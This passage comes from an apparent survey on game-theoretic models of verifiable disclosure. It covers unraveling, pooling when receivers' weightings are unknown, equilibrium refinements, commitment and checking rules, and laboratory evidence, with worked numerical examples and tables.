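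The all-or-nothing rule hurts the lopsided candidates because their silence looks the same as that of the candidate with (0,0). If they could prove that their skills average 0.5 without proving either skill, she would rate them at 0.5. The candidate with (0,0) could not make that claim, so she would identify him by his silence. As in Celik and Drugov's model, the total would unravel, and she would learn each candidate's total but not the balance between the two skills.

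### Showing one number out of two

Senders may also be able to disclose one attribute at a time. Farina and Leccese study this possibility in a second version of their guessing game. The sender now has two numbers, each equally likely to be anything from 1 to 5, and he can show both, either one or neither. The receiver guesses both numbers, and the computer picks one of them at random to determine the payoffs. If her guess for that number is *a*, the sender gets

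110 − 20|5 − *a*|^1.4

points. Guesses of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 are therefore worth about −29.3, 16.9, 57.2, 90 and 110 points to him. Each step up is worth less than the one before. Two guesses of 2 give him 16.9 points on average, whereas a guess of 1 and a guess of 3 give him only 14.0. The sender's payoff thus favors balance, much as the employer's rating does.

Full disclosure is one equilibrium. The receiver guesses 1 for any number she doesn't see, so a sender never gains by hiding a number, and he does worse if he hides any number above 1.

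In a second equilibrium, senders with (1,1), (1,2), (2,1), (2,2), (1,3) and (3,1) show nothing, and everyone else discloses. The receiver guesses (2,2) if she sees neither number, and if she sees only one, she guesses that the other is 1.

Her best response to silence is to guess (2,2). The first number is 1 in three of the six silent pairs, 2 in two and 3 in one. Her payoff for each number is 110 − 20 × |error|^1.4, so she loses about 13.3 points on average if she guesses 2, about 15.5 if she guesses 1 and much more if she guesses 3. The same is true of the second number.

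Given those guesses, each sender compares his payoff from silence with the payoff he would get if the receiver knew both his numbers. The order of the numbers doesn't matter.

| Sender's numbers | Payoff if the receiver knows both | Payoff from silence | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | −29.3 | 16.9 | silent |
| 1 and 2 | −6.2 | 16.9 | silent |
| 1 and 3 | 14.0 | 16.9 | silent |
| 2 and 2 | 16.9 | 16.9 | indifferent, stays silent |
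| 1 and 4 | 30.4 | 16.9 | discloses |
| 2 and 3 | 37.1 | 16.9 | discloses |

A sender with (1,3) would earn more by staying silent than by showing only the 3. If he showed only the 3, the receiver would guess 1 for the hidden number, and he would get 14.0 points, the same as if he had shown both. If he hid both, she would guess 2 for each. He would then lose 40.3 points if the computer picked the 3 and gain 46.2 if it picked the 1. Since each is equally likely, he would gain about 2.9 points on average. If his payoff rose by the same amount with each step in her guess, he would be indifferent between silence and showing the 3. In the experiment, however, senders with a 1 and a 3 showed only the 3 more often than they stayed silent.

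The equilibrium depends on the receiver guessing lower when one number is missing than when both are. If she saw a 3 and guessed 2 for the other number, a sender with (1,3) would get 37.1 points by showing the 3, so he would no longer stay silent. Her lower guess is reasonable because, once she has seen one number, only the other is uncertain, and the usual chain applies to it. A sender with a 4 and a 2 would show both so that she didn't assume the 2 was a 1. When both numbers are missing, she has to allow for a mixture of pairs, some of which include a 2 or a 3.

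Like the extra equilibrium in the one-number game, this one exists only if the receiver must guess whole numbers. If she could guess fractions, her best guess for each number after silence would be about 1.6, and silence would be worth roughly 0 points to the sender. Senders with (1,3) and (2,2) would then disclose, so the equilibrium would fail.

But the two-number pool is more robust than the one-number pool. In the one-number game, the receiver is only just willing to guess 2 after silence, so her guess falls to 1 if type 2 discloses even rarely. In the two-number game, 2 is strictly her best guess for each number after silence. Farina and Leccese calculate that this holds as long as senders with (2,2) disclose less than 65% of the time.

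They also find two other equilibria in the two-number game. In these, when a sender hides only one number, the receiver guesses that it is 2 in at least some cases. Both equilibria disappear if indifferent senders sometimes disclose, which Farina and Leccese think is plausible because people may prefer to be open when they lose nothing by it. If indifferent senders disclose with some small probability, full disclosure is the only outcome left in the one-number game. In the two-number game, two outcomes remain: full disclosure, and silence by senders with the six weakest pairs.

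## Why full disclosure and silence can both be equilibria

In most of the models so far, full disclosure and some form of silence or vagueness are both equilibria. The two have the same players, payoffs and evidence, and differ only in what the receiver concludes from a message. In each equilibrium, her conclusion fits what senders do.

The earlier example has four types, A = (1,0), B = (0,1), C = (0.64,0.64) and D = (0,0). The sender's payoff is the square root of his rating, and he doesn't know which attribute the receiver cares about. A, B and D can all stay silent, because silence then gives them a payoff of 0.577, while disclosure would give A and B an expected payoff of only 0.5. But if all four types disclose, silence never occurs, and the receiver can assume that a silent sender would be D. Silence would then give a payoff of 0, so no type gains by it. In both cases, what senders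 do never contradicts the receiver's belief about silence.

Full disclosure is much less secure without D. If only A, B and C exist and the receiver is certain that a silent sender is A, silence yields an average rating of 0.5, because one kind of receiver gives 1 and the other gives 0. A and B are then just willing to disclose. But if she allows even a 1% chance that he is B, silence yields about 0.55 for both of them, so they prefer it. Full disclosure therefore requires her to be completely certain about a silent sender's type, even though no sender stays silent in that equilibrium. When D exists, she can assign up to a 50% chance to a silent sender being A or B, and they will still disclose.

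### A separate suspicion for each receiver

Silence is riskier if each receiver suspects that the sender is weak on the attribute she cares about. A receiver who cares about attribute 1 then assumes that a silent sender is (0,1), and one who cares about attribute 2 assumes that he is (1,0). Both rate him 0.

These separate suspicions can determine whether full disclosure is possible. Suppose the laptops of the two sellers in the earlier example, (1,0) and (0,1), are equally common, and each seller believes there is an 80% chance that the buyer cares only about the attribute his laptop lacks. She pays her estimate of the attribute she cares about, so each seller expects 0.2 from disclosing. If every buyer assumed that a silent seller had the same one of these laptops, the seller of the other one would expect 0.8 from staying silent, so he would not disclose. But if each buyer assumed that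 a silent seller's laptop lacked what she wanted, a silent seller would get nothing, and both sellers would disclose.

Lemma 1 of Hagenbach and colleagues rules this out when receivers attribute the silence to a single type. In a full-disclosure equilibrium of that kind, all receivers who hear an unexpected message must attribute it to the same type, whatever their tastes. The lemma assumes that every combination of sender and receiver types is possible. It also uses sequential equilibrium, the slightly stricter concept that Milgrom used, which requires beliefs after an unexpected message to be the limit of beliefs that would make sense if senders occasionally made mistakes.

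A buyer who cares about batteries initially thinks (0,1) is four times as likely as (1,0), because sellers' beliefs about buyers are correct on average. A buyer who cares about screens starts with the opposite odds. Suppose the seller of (1,0) is a thousand times as likely as the seller of (0,1) to fall silent by mistake. After silence, the odds in favor of (1,0) are 250 to 1 for the first buyer and 4,000 to 1 for the second. As the ratio of mistake probabilities grows, both buyers become certain that the laptop is (1,0). The same ratio can't also shrink to zero, as it would have to for one of them to become certain of (0,1) instead.

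The lemma doesn't apply if buyers remain unsure. If the two sellers are equally prone to mistakes, each buyer keeps the odds she started with and thinks it 80% likely that a silent seller lacks what she wants. Silence then gives a seller the same payoff as disclosure, 0.2, so full disclosure is still an equilibrium, but only just. Buyers can hold these different, less extreme suspicions only because a buyer's tastes are evidence about which laptop she is likely to be offered. In the example with types A to D, tastes provide no such evidence. Every receiver starts with the same beliefs and observes the same silence, so under sequential equilibrium they must all draw the same conclusion, whether or not they are certain.

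Weaker definitions of equilibrium allow the separate suspicions. In *Supplement to "Certifiable Pre-Play Communication"*, Hagenbach, Koessler and Perez-Richet (2014) use a definition that requires off-path beliefs only to respect the evidence, and note that most papers call this perfect Bayesian equilibrium. Full disclosure is then possible if types have an evidence base and every message has a worst-case type once the other players' types are known. When the receiver's weighting is known, the type with the lowest score is always a worst case. So if every type can prove itself, full disclosure is an equilibrium in this weaker sense, whatever senders believe about the weighting.

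Hagenbach and colleagues acknowledge that this approach gives up consistency between beliefs. In the example with types A to D, two receivers with the same information would have to be certain of opposite facts just because they wanted different things. Real buyers may think that way, but a theory that relies on this assumes a bias as well as skepticism.

### Outcomes between disclosure and silence

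There can also be many equilibria between the two extremes. Titova and Zhang (2025), in *Persuasion with Verifiable Information*, study a receiver who chooses from a finite list of actions and a sender who cares only about which one she picks. He can make any true statement, and his type may have any number of attributes. Suppose an outcome assigns one definite action to each type. It is an equilibrium outcome if and only if it meets two conditions:

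- Each type does at least as well as it would by proving exactly what it is.
- Each action is the receiver's best choice, given the types to which the outcome assigns it.

To support such an outcome, the receiver attributes any unexpected statement to the types that would lead her to take the lowest action.

Suppose a product has two attributes, each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A regulator approves it if she expects their average to be at least two thirds. If sellers disclose everything, she approves 22% of products. If instead every seller whose product averages at least 0.5 discloses only that fact, the expected average among these products is exactly two thirds, so she approves them all, which is half of all products. As with the pass mark, sellers with high scores lose nothing by pooling. The cutoff could also be anywhere between 0.5 and two thirds. With a cutoff of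 0.6, she approves 32% of products.

Economists often compare such outcomes with what a sender could achieve by committing to a disclosure policy before learning his type. Here commitment wouldn't help, since no policy could get more than half of products approved. Titova and Zhang prove that, in general, commitment doesn't help when there are two actions and types vary continuously. With more actions, a sender may not be able to keep to the policy he would have chosen in advance.

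*Withholding Verifiable Information* gives an example with three actions. Quality is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The buyer buys nothing if she expects quality below 0.5, the product alone if she expects between 0.5 and 0.75, and the product with an add-on if she expects more. The seller earns 1 from the bundle. His average profit depends on what he earns from the product alone:

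| Profit from the product alone | Full disclosure | Seller's best equilibrium | Best policy with commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.563 | 0.563 |
| 0.6 | 0.400 | 0.609 | 0.613 |

In the middle row, the seller gets the buyer to take the bundle by pooling products of quality above about 0.69 with some of quality between 0.25 and 0.31. In the last row, his best policy would be to sell some products of quality up to 0.83 without the add-on. But once he knew that quality was above 0.75, he would prove it and sell the bundle instead. Being unable to commit to the best policy costs him less than 1% of his profit.

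Any profit between what the seller earns under full disclosure and what it earns in its best equilibrium is also an equilibrium profit. According to the paper, some standard tests for discarding implausible equilibria don't narrow this range.

*From Design to Disclosure* reaches a similar conclusion when the receiver can choose from a continuous range of actions. Its main theorem makes three assumptions:

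- A sender never does better by proving his type than by leaving the receiver with any belief that allows for it.
- Every message has a worst-case type.
- Types vary continuously, and small changes in the receiver's belief can make her choose close to any action that was already among her best.

Under these assumptions, for any pair of average payoffs that commitment could give the sender and receiver, the disclosure game has equilibria with payoffs arbitrarily close to that pair.

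The buyer who can prove to a monopolist how much she values a good meets all three conditions. Suppose her value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If she proves it, he charges that much and she gains nothing. If she says nothing, he charges 0.5, and her average gain is 0.125. She can do better by saying which of the ranges 0.5 to 1, 0.25 to 0.5, 0.125 to 0.25 and so on contains her value. The monopolist then charges the lowest value in the range, and her average gain is about 0.167. If she says anything else, he assumes the highest value her statement allows, so she gains nothing by deviating. The theorem implies that other equilibria bring her average gain as close as one likes to 0.25, the most she could get with commitment.

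This can fail when a few types are common. Suppose 60% of buyers value the good at 2 and the rest value it at 1. With commitment, a third of the high-value buyers could be identified. The remaining buyers would be evenly split between the two values, so the monopolist would be willing to charge them 1. Without commitment, every high-value buyer would join this pool, and the monopolist would charge 2. Buyers therefore gain nothing in any equilibrium. The paper shows that the problem disappears when each type is rare enough.

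The first assumption explains why the standard model of quality disclosure has no such range. A risk-averse seller whose quality is a single number might want to commit to silence, but the best type would disclose once he knew his quality. Types A and B meet the assumption when they are the only types, because pooling with each other always gives each a payoff of at least 0.5. They fail it if D also exists, because a receiver who was nearly certain that they were D would give them less than 0.5.

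The theorem also applies to insurance. Some people worry that if the law lets insurers use genetic information that customers volunteer, everyone will be forced to volunteer it. The theorem shows that this may happen, but that customers could also end up better off than if they could prove nothing. The effect of such a law therefore depends partly on which equilibrium follows.

### When the receiver's suspicion is unreasonable

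*A Role for Cheap Talk in Disclosure* (Wu, 2022) shows that if senders care only about the receiver's action and can prove every true statement, then for any equilibrium with pooling there is a full-disclosure equilibrium in which no type of sender does better than in the original. This is because a type that did worse by pooling than by revealing itself would prove its type. Senders therefore share an interest in having the receiver interpret silence more favorably, and several arguments for selecting an equilibrium start from this interest.

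Gieczewski and Titova give a political example. A centrist incumbent knows whether a left-wing or a right-wing challenger would be better for voters. Both possibilities are equally likely, and he can either prove which is true or stay silent. A voter gets 1 from the better challenger, 0 from the worse one and 0.9 from reelecting the incumbent. In one equilibrium, he stays silent in both cases and she reelects him. In another, he reveals the truth and loses. The second equilibrium requires that, if he stayed silent, she would be at least 90% sure he was hiding one particular answer, even though he has exactly the same reason to hide either.

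The undefeated-equilibrium test restricts such beliefs by comparing equilibria. Suppose nobody sends a certain message in the equilibrium being tested, but some types send it in another. If all those types do at least as well in the other equilibrium, and at least one does strictly better, the receiver must believe that the message comes from those types, with probabilities given by Bayes' rule. If the equilibrium being tested no longer holds under this belief, it is defeated.

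Celik and Drugov apply the test to sellers who can reveal both attributes of a product or only their average, the score. Under full disclosure, no seller reveals only a score of 0.4. In the equilibrium where sellers reveal only the score, every seller with a score of 0.4 does so and earns about 0.218. The seller of (0.4,0.4) earns the same as under full disclosure, and the others earn more. The test therefore requires buyers who see only a score of 0.4 to expect 0.4 on each attribute, instead of assuming the product is (0.8,0). But then the seller of (0.8,0), who earns only 0.200 by disclosing both attributes, would reveal only the score, so the score equilibrium defeats full disclosure. No other equilibrium defeats the score equilibrium, because the seller with the highest score in any different pool would earn more by revealing that score.

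The test can miss a very similar problem, because it covers only messages that nobody sends. Suppose types A to D must either prove exactly what they are or stay silent. Under full disclosure, D can stay silent and the receiver will still identify him, because he is the only silent type. Since D uses silence, the test doesn't apply to it and can't rule out this equilibrium, even though A, B and D would all gain if they were silent together.

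### Deviations by a group

The coalition-proofness test of Gieczewski and Titova covers that case. In this test, a group of types announces which messages its members will send, which can include messages already in use. The announcement defeats an equilibrium if, once the receiver believes it, every member gets the same payoff and gains by joining, and no outsider who would also gain can send those messages. A, B and D can announce that they will all stay silent. Each would get 0.577, compared with 0.5, 0.5 and 0 under full disclosure. C could stay silent too, but he wouldn't gain because he already gets 0.8, so full disclosure fails the test.

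They also give an algorithm that finds every equilibrium that passes. It looks for the group that can get the highest common payoff using messages that no other remaining type can send, removes that group, and repeats the search among the remaining types. Each group's payoff must be no higher than the previous group's and no lower than what any remaining type could guarantee itself. If no group qualifies at some step, that run produces no equilibrium.

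| Step | Senders prove their exact type or stay silent | Senders can make any true statement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | C discloses and gets 0.8 | C discloses and gets 0.8 |
| 2 | A, B and D stay silent and get 0.577 | A and B prove they are one of those two and get 0.707 |
| 3 | No types remain | D is identified and gets 0 |

In the first step, all four types could stay silent, but that would give them only 0.640. In the second step, A and B would like to separate from D. To do so, they need a message that proves they are A or B without proving which. Silence can't separate them, because D can also stay silent. As before, their pool with D breaks up if D makes up more than half of it, and under the all-or-nothing rule the algorithm then selects full disclosure.

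The test doesn't always select the equilibrium that is best for senders on average. In an example by Gieczewski and Titova, products have high or low quality and a second attribute, A or B, that hurts the seller whenever buyers learn about it. The four combinations are equally common. If all sellers pool, each earns about 0.71. But sellers of high-quality products can prove just their quality and earn 1 each, leaving the others with 0. Only this outcome passes the test, even though it lowers the average to 0.5. As with the score, buyers learn the quality but not the other attribute.

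The test doesn't always favor pooling either. Suppose the payoff from pooling any two groups lies between the payoffs they would get separately, and each type can prove itself. Then no pool can do better than its best member, so the algorithm can remove types one at a time from the top, as in ordinary unraveling. A and B don't meet the first condition, because they do better pooled than separate.

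Sometimes no equilibrium passes the test. Gieczewski and Titova describe three types and two messages, *a* and *b*. Type 2 can send only *a*, type 3 can send only *b*, and type 1 can send either. In the only equilibrium, types 1 and 3 send *b* and get 0.4 each, while type 2 sends *a* and gets 0. Types 1 and 2 could both get 0.5 by announcing that they will send *a*. But then only type 3 would send *b*, anyone sending *b* would get 0.9, and type 1 would want to switch back. The equilibrium therefore fails the test because of a deviation that wouldn't last. Gieczewski and Titova prove that this can't happen when there are only two types, or when senders can combine any two messages into an "either–or" statement and pooling never gives them less than the worse-off group would get separately. Types A to D meet both of these last two conditions when they can make any true statement.

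These tests make pooling more plausible in the examples with unknown weightings, but they assume a lot about how receivers interpret silence. The announcements are imaginary, so a receiver must work out for herself which group would benefit and then believe that exactly this group is silent. She might do better by refusing to draw that inference, but in these games she cannot commit to a rule in advance.

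### Conditions that leave only full disclosure

The question of selection doesn't arise if full disclosure is the only possible outcome. Wu proves that it is when four conditions hold:

- The sender can prove any true statement.
- The receiver's action is a number that she can choose freely from an interval.
- The sender always wants that number to be higher.
- For each type, each further increase in the action adds less to the receiver's payoff than the one before.

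The last condition gives the receiver a single best action for any belief. Suppose a pool contains types for whom she would choose different actions if she knew the truth. If she took the highest of those actions, or a higher one, for the whole pool, it would be too high for some of them and too low for none, so she would gain by reducing it. Her action for the pool must therefore be lower than the one the top member could get by disclosing, so he leaves. Types with the same ideal action may stay pooled, but the receiver acts exactly as she would if she could tell them apart.

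This argument works for any number of attributes, but it needs all four conditions, as Wu shows with two counterexamples. In one, types run from 1 to 5, the receiver wants to match the type, and the sender wants her action to be close to 3. Types 1 and 5 can pool, as can 2 and 4, because she chooses 3 in response to either pair. In the other, the receiver's payoff violates the last condition. She would choose 0.5 for one type and −2 for the other, but she chooses 1 if she thinks the second type has a probability of one third. Both types therefore prefer to pool.

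Unknown weightings break the third condition. Each receiver's rating is still a number, and A would disclose if he knew that the receiver cared about attribute 1. But he doesn't know which kind of receiver he faces, and pooling with B lowers his rating with one kind and raises it with the other, so there is no single action for him to try to raise. If he cares only about his average rating, that average can serve as the action, and Wu's conclusion holds again. The regulator who can only approve or reject breaks a different condition, because she can't choose freely from an interval.

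An audience with mixed tastes can have the same effect as an unknown weighting, even if the sender knows how many people want what. In Wu's model of an election, an incumbent is competent or not and favors policy *a* or policy *b*. All voters reject an incompetent incumbent, but one group wants a competent supporter of *a* and the other wants a competent supporter of *b*. Suppose 40% of voters are in the first group and value getting their policy at 2, while the other 60% value getting theirs at 1. A voter loses 1 if a competent incumbent favors the other policy. Each voter also has a personal leaning for or against the incumbent, equally likely to be anywhere between −0.5 and 0.5.

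If a competent incumbent reveals his policy, he gets 40% of the vote when he favors *a* and 60% when he favors *b*. If he instead proves only that he is competent, and voters think there is an 80% chance that he favors *b*, the larger group still supports him unanimously. A tenth of the smaller group also votes for him, because the chance of getting *a* is worth more to these voters, and he wins 64% of the vote. Both kinds of competent incumbent therefore prefer to prove their competence without revealing their policy. Full disclosure is also an equilibrium, provided that voters suspect the worst of an incumbent who won't name his policy.

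## Rules an evaluator can set in advance

In the games so far, the receiver decides how to respond to silence after it occurs, so her response must be the best one for her at that point. If she can commit to a rule before the sender decides whether to speak, she can threaten a response she would not want to carry out.

*Evidence in Games and Mechanisms* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2025) gives an example in which committing to a rule in advance greatly helps the receiver. The sender's type is a whole number from 1 to 1,000. Type 1,000 has no evidence and is twice as common as each of the other types, which can prove their number or stay silent. The sender wants a high guess, and the receiver gains only if her guess is exactly right. Without commitment, she guesses 1,000 after silence, because that is always the most likely silent type. Every type therefore stays silent, and she is right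 2 times in 1,001. If she commits to guessing 0 after silence, every type with evidence proves its number, and she is right 999 times in 1,001.

In the same example, commitment doesn't help a receiver who wants to minimize her squared error. Without commitment, types above 61 disclose, and she guesses about 61.8 after silence, the average of the silent types. Committing to a slightly lower guess would make a few more types disclose, but her guess was already close to the truth for those types. *Evidence Games* (Hart, Kremer and Perry, 2017) shows more generally that, under natural conditions, the outcome is the same whether the receiver commits in advance or responds afterwards, when the sender always wants a higher reward. A sender who doesn't know the receiver's weighting has no single reward to raise, so commitment can still matter to him.

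### Four rules for two lopsided systems

Suppose systems A = (1,0) and B = (0,1) are equally common. With the square-root payoff used earlier, a sender who doesn't know which attribute the receiver cares about gets 0.707 if both types stay silent and expects 0.5 if he discloses. The receiver wants to minimize the squared error of her rating. Four rules might get both types to disclose.

| Rule | Who discloses | What the receiver learns | Would she want to break it? |
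|---|---|---|---|
| Announce the weighting | The type with the higher score; neither has to if they tie | The score, but not always the attributes | Not if the weights are her true ones |
| Score every undisclosed attribute at its minimum | Both | Everything | Yes, if anyone stays silent |
| Require a minimum on each attribute | Neither | Only that the system fails | Yes, unless one weak attribute really is disqualifying |
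| Require a report on every attribute | Both | Everything | Only when she has to punish a missing report |

Announcing the weighting in advance removes the risk that made silence attractive, so disclosure unravels as usual. If the receiver announces a weight of 0.7 on attribute 1, A discloses his score of 0.7, and the receiver can identify B from his silence.

But the announcement restores unraveling only along the announced total. A system with (0.7,0.7) also scores 0.7. If senders can prove a score without proving the attributes behind it, this system and A can make the same statement, and the receiver can't tell which of them has a zero. If she announces equal weights, A and B tie, which is a problem if she later needs to know how a system performs on one attribute. Announcing a weighting can also reveal a buyer's taste, and Celik's seller would charge her more if he knew it.

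The second rule works without revealing the weighting. A silent sender is now rated 0, so A shows his 1. He needn't show his other attribute because the rule already counts it as 0. If (0,0) is a possible type, assuming that a silent sender has zeros on both attributes is the usual skeptical belief. If only A and B exist, the receiver knows that no silent sender deserves two zeros, and she would rather rate him at 0.5. This situation never arises as long as senders believe she will apply the rule and all of them have something to show.

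Suppose that one sender in ten has no test results, and that his system is equally likely to be A or B. Without commitment, everyone stays silent, because silence could come from either system and so is worth more than 0.5 to both. The receiver's average squared error is then 0.25. With commitment, she can reduce this error without rating silence at zero. Any rating below 0.25 makes silence worth less than 0.5, the square root of 0.25. With a rating just below 0.25, her squared error averages about 0.31 for the senders without results and zero for everyone else, or about 0.03 overall. Once the others had disclosed, she would still prefer to rate the silent senders at 0.5.

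If the receiver sets a minimum on each attribute, say 0.3, A and B have no reason to speak, because both fail whatever they prove. A system with (0.64,0.64) can prove that it clears both minimums without revealing its exact values. But the receiver may be tempted to make exceptions to the rule. If only A and B fail, a silent system averages 0.5 on the attribute she cares about, which is better than a system that passes with exactly 0.3 on each.

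Compulsory reporting reveals both systems, so their senders can no longer insure themselves by staying silent. The rule needs a penalty for missing reports, which the receiver may hesitate to impose on a sender who has no results. Someone must also verify every attribute.

### Checking one attribute

A receiver who can verify only one attribute may still learn all of them. Carroll and Egorov (2019), in *Strategic Communication with Minimal Verification*, consider a firm that can test a job candidate's math or his coding but not both. The candidate wants the firm to think the sum of his two skills is high. He can claim anything about them, and the firm can check his claims only with the one test.

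The firm asks a candidate what share of his total skill is math, and gives him the math test with that probability and the coding test otherwise. A candidate with 0.8 in math and 0.2 in coding should answer 80%. Whichever test he takes, the firm can work out the other skill from the result and the share. If he answers 50% instead, a math score of 0.8 makes the firm think his total is 1.6, but a coding score of 0.2 makes it think his total is 0.4. Each test is equally likely, so the firm's estimate averages 1, his true total, and he gains nothing by lying.

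Their general result gives the exact condition for learning everything this way. Let *V(a₁,a₂)* be the sender's payoff when the receiver believes his attributes are *a₁* and *a₂*, with *V(0,0)* = 0. With two attributes, full learning is possible if and only if

*V(a₁,a₂)* ≤ *V(a₁,0)* + *V(0,a₂)*

for every pair. To see why, suppose that the receiver checks attribute 1 with probability *p* after hearing the report (*a₁,a₂*). A sender with (*a₁*,0) could make the same report and get away with it with probability *p*, so honesty requires *pV(a₁,a₂)* ≤ *V(a₁,0)*. For a sender with (0,*a₂*), it requires (1 − *p*)*V(a₁,a₂)* ≤ *V(0,a₂)*. Adding the two gives the condition. With more attributes, the condition compares the whole with every weighted collection of its parts in which each attribute has a total weight of 1.

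The sender who doesn't know the receiver's weighting satisfies this condition. His expected payoff is ½√*a₁* + ½√*a₂*, so the two sides are equal. If A claims to be (1,1), the receiver tosses a coin to choose which attribute to check. He gets 1 if she checks attribute 1 and 0 if she checks attribute 2, for an average of 0.5, the same as he gets by telling the truth. Risk aversion made silence attractive, but it does not weaken this rule. Carroll and Egorov prove that any such rule that works for a risk-neutral sender also works for a risk-averse one, because lying exposes the sender to a gamble over what the receiver will believe, which he avoids by being honest.

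The condition fails if the payoff depends on the weaker attribute. Both A and B then get 0 by being honest and 1 by passing as (1,1). The receiver would have to check attribute 2 every time to deter A and attribute 1 every time to deter B, so single checks cannot fully enforce a minimum on each attribute. Single checks can reveal everything when the payoff is a sum. They also work when only the stronger attribute counts, because the receiver can always check the one the sender reports as higher.

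When the payoff is a sum, the receiver doesn't have to commit to the checking probabilities, since she expects to reach the same conclusion whichever attribute she checks. But if a check takes even a little effort or money and the sender has already reported both attributes, she will want to skip it, and senders who foresee this will lie. The firm avoids this problem by asking only for a share, so it still needs the test to learn how skilled the candidate is. Asking for a share also protects a candidate who is slightly wrong about his own skills, since a small mistake in a report of exact values would look like a lie.

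### Accepting or rejecting after one check

Glazer and Rubinstein (2004), in *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, had earlier studied a receiver who checks at most one attribute and then accepts or rejects. The sender always wants to be accepted, while the receiver wants to make as few mistakes as possible.

Suppose the evaluator wants to accept only (1,1), and a sender claims to have it. If she rejects him, she may be rejecting an honest sender. If she checks attribute 1 and accepts a good result, A, which is (1,0), can be accepted by making the same claim. If she checks attribute 2, B, which is (0,1), can do the same. Under any rule, the probabilities of a mistake about (1,1), A and B therefore add up to at least 1. Glazer and Rubinstein call this the L-principle. If these three systems and (0,0) are equally common, she makes a mistake at least a quarter of the time. She can achieve that minimum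 by tossing a coin to choose which attribute to check, but also by rejecting everyone.

They prove that, with two attributes and finitely many types, only constraints of this kind matter. Minimizing mistakes subject to them is a linear programming problem, and its solution gives the mistakes made under the best rule. The receiver needs no randomization beyond a fair coin, and under the best rule she is wrong at most a third of the time.

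The evaluator also has no reason to break the best rule afterwards. In the example, A and B both claim to be (1,1). If she checks attribute 1 and finds it good, the system is equally likely to be (1,1) or A, so accepting is no worse than rejecting. *The Importance of Commitment Power in Games with Imperfect Evidence* shows that this depends on accurate evidence, because a receiver may gain from commitment when evidence can be wrong.

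A single check does better when strength on one attribute can make up for weakness on the other. Suppose each attribute is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the receiver wants systems whose attributes add up to at least 1. If she always checks attribute 1 and accepts values of at least 0.5, she is wrong a quarter of the time. If she lets the sender choose which attribute to show and accepts values of at least two thirds, she is wrong a sixth of the time, and no rule does better. She still errs in favor of lopsided systems, accepting (0.7, 0.1) and rejecting (0.6, 0.6).

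With three attributes, random checks can beat any fixed rule. Suppose each attribute is equally likely to be good or bad, and the evaluator wants at least two to be good. She can ask the sender to name two good ones and check one at random. Her only mistake is to accept systems with one good attribute, which happens half the time she faces one, so she is wrong 19% of the time overall. Without randomizing, she would be wrong at least 25% of the time.

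In *Checking Cheap Talk*, Ball and Gao (2025) assume no commitment and study when the seller gains by steering the check toward his best attributes. Suppose the four laptops are equally common and a buyer values each at its number of good attributes. At a price of 0.9, the seller can name his better attribute, and the buyer checks it and buys if it is good. He sells 75% of the time, compared with 50% if he says nothing. At a price of 1.2, only (1,1) is worth buying, so the buyer would rather check the attribute he didn't name, and this equilibrium no longer exists.

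### When a rule makes people worse off

Learning more about a product doesn't always leave buyers better off, because the seller may change his price. Sun gives an example with a product of known quality 1 whose position on the line of tastes is equally likely to be *a* or 1 − *a*. If *a* is 0.3, a seller who stays silent charges 0.5 and sells to everyone. If a law forces him to disclose the position, he charges 0.65 and loses the buyers who learn that the product doesn't suit them.

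| | Price | Buyers who accept | Profit | Buyers' average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 0.50 | 100% | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| Compulsory disclosure | 0.65 | 65% | 0.42 | 0.12 |

Compulsory disclosure always lowers the seller's profit in this example. It also hurts buyers on average if the product is more than about 0.17 from the nearer end of the line. For products closer to the ends, silence leaves buyers with little or no gain, and disclosure helps them.

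*Public Report, Price, and Quality* (Ma and Mak, 2014) finds that buyers can gain when a public agency reports less. In the model, a monopolist sets the levels of two qualities in each version of a product. Buyers all value the first quality equally but differ in how much they value the second. The agency commits to reporting either both qualities or a weighted average of them.

If the agency reports each quality separately, the monopolist skimps on the second quality in the versions meant for less keen buyers, so that it can charge the keenest ones more. Buyers who see only a weighted average can't tell the mix, so they assume the firm reached that average as cheaply as possible. The agency can use this by giving the first quality a low weight, which makes the second a cheaper way to raise the average.

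For example, suppose every buyer values a unit of the first quality at 1, values for a unit of the second are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and providing an amount q of either quality costs q²/2. Ma and Mak's formulas imply that switching from a full report to the weighted average that is best for buyers raises their average gain from 0.33 to 0.48 and lowers the firm's profit from 1.17 to 1.01. The firm would gain by hiring its own certifier to reveal both qualities, so the agency has to forbid that. If firms compete on price, the two kinds of report lead to the same outcome, because the agency can choose weights that reproduce the effect of a full report.

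Announcing weights has a further drawback if senders can improve an attribute's measured value without improving what it is meant to measure. Ball (2019), in *Scoring Strategic Agents*, gives the example of a borrower who spreads spending over several credit cards, which improves one figure in his credit score without making him less likely to default. In the model, a sender distorts a feature more when it carries more weight and when he is better at distorting it. The receiver could subtract the distortion if all senders were equally good at it, but some are better than others, so she can't tell real strength from skill at manipulation.

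The evaluator would like to promise to put less weight on a feature that senders can distort, but she would later want to break that promise. Suppose there is one feature, and that quality, measurement error and the ability to distort each have a variance of 1. Without commitment, she ends up with a weight of about 0.453. The best weight to commit to is 0.424. Senders then distort less, which makes the feature more reliable, so once she sees it she would want to use a weight of 0.459. Keeping the promise helps only slightly here, reducing her average squared error from 0.547 to 0.544.

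When quality has several features, an intermediary can help the receiver by showing her only a total score. Ball finds that the best score generally puts less weight on some features than she would choose if she saw them, and more on others, so that it is still right on average. When measurement errors are unrelated, the most underweighted features are those that are informative but much easier for some senders to distort than for others. The receiver knows she would choose different weights, but she can't correct them from the total alone. If she insisted on seeing every feature, she would use her preferred weights, and senders would distort the features in response.

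## Evidence from laboratories and markets

Disclosure can unravel only if receivers draw the right conclusion from silence. Experimenters can test this in laboratory games because they set the payoffs and see what each sender hid. It is harder to tell why a seller in a market said nothing.

### One number

In *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2015) had 324 people play 45 rounds of the guessing game with the numbers 1 to 5. Receivers could guess in steps of one half, which makes unraveling the only equilibrium outcome. Some participants kept the same role throughout, while others switched at random between sender and receiver. In one group, players saw the true number, the guess and their own payoff after every round.

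| | No feedback, fixed roles | No feedback, changing roles | Feedback, changing roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senders who disclosed a 1 | 11% | 11% | 11% |
| Senders who disclosed a 2 | 42% | 43% | 50% |
| Senders who disclosed a 3 | 82% | 78% | 85% |
| Average guess after silence | 2.24 | 2.28 | 1.90 |
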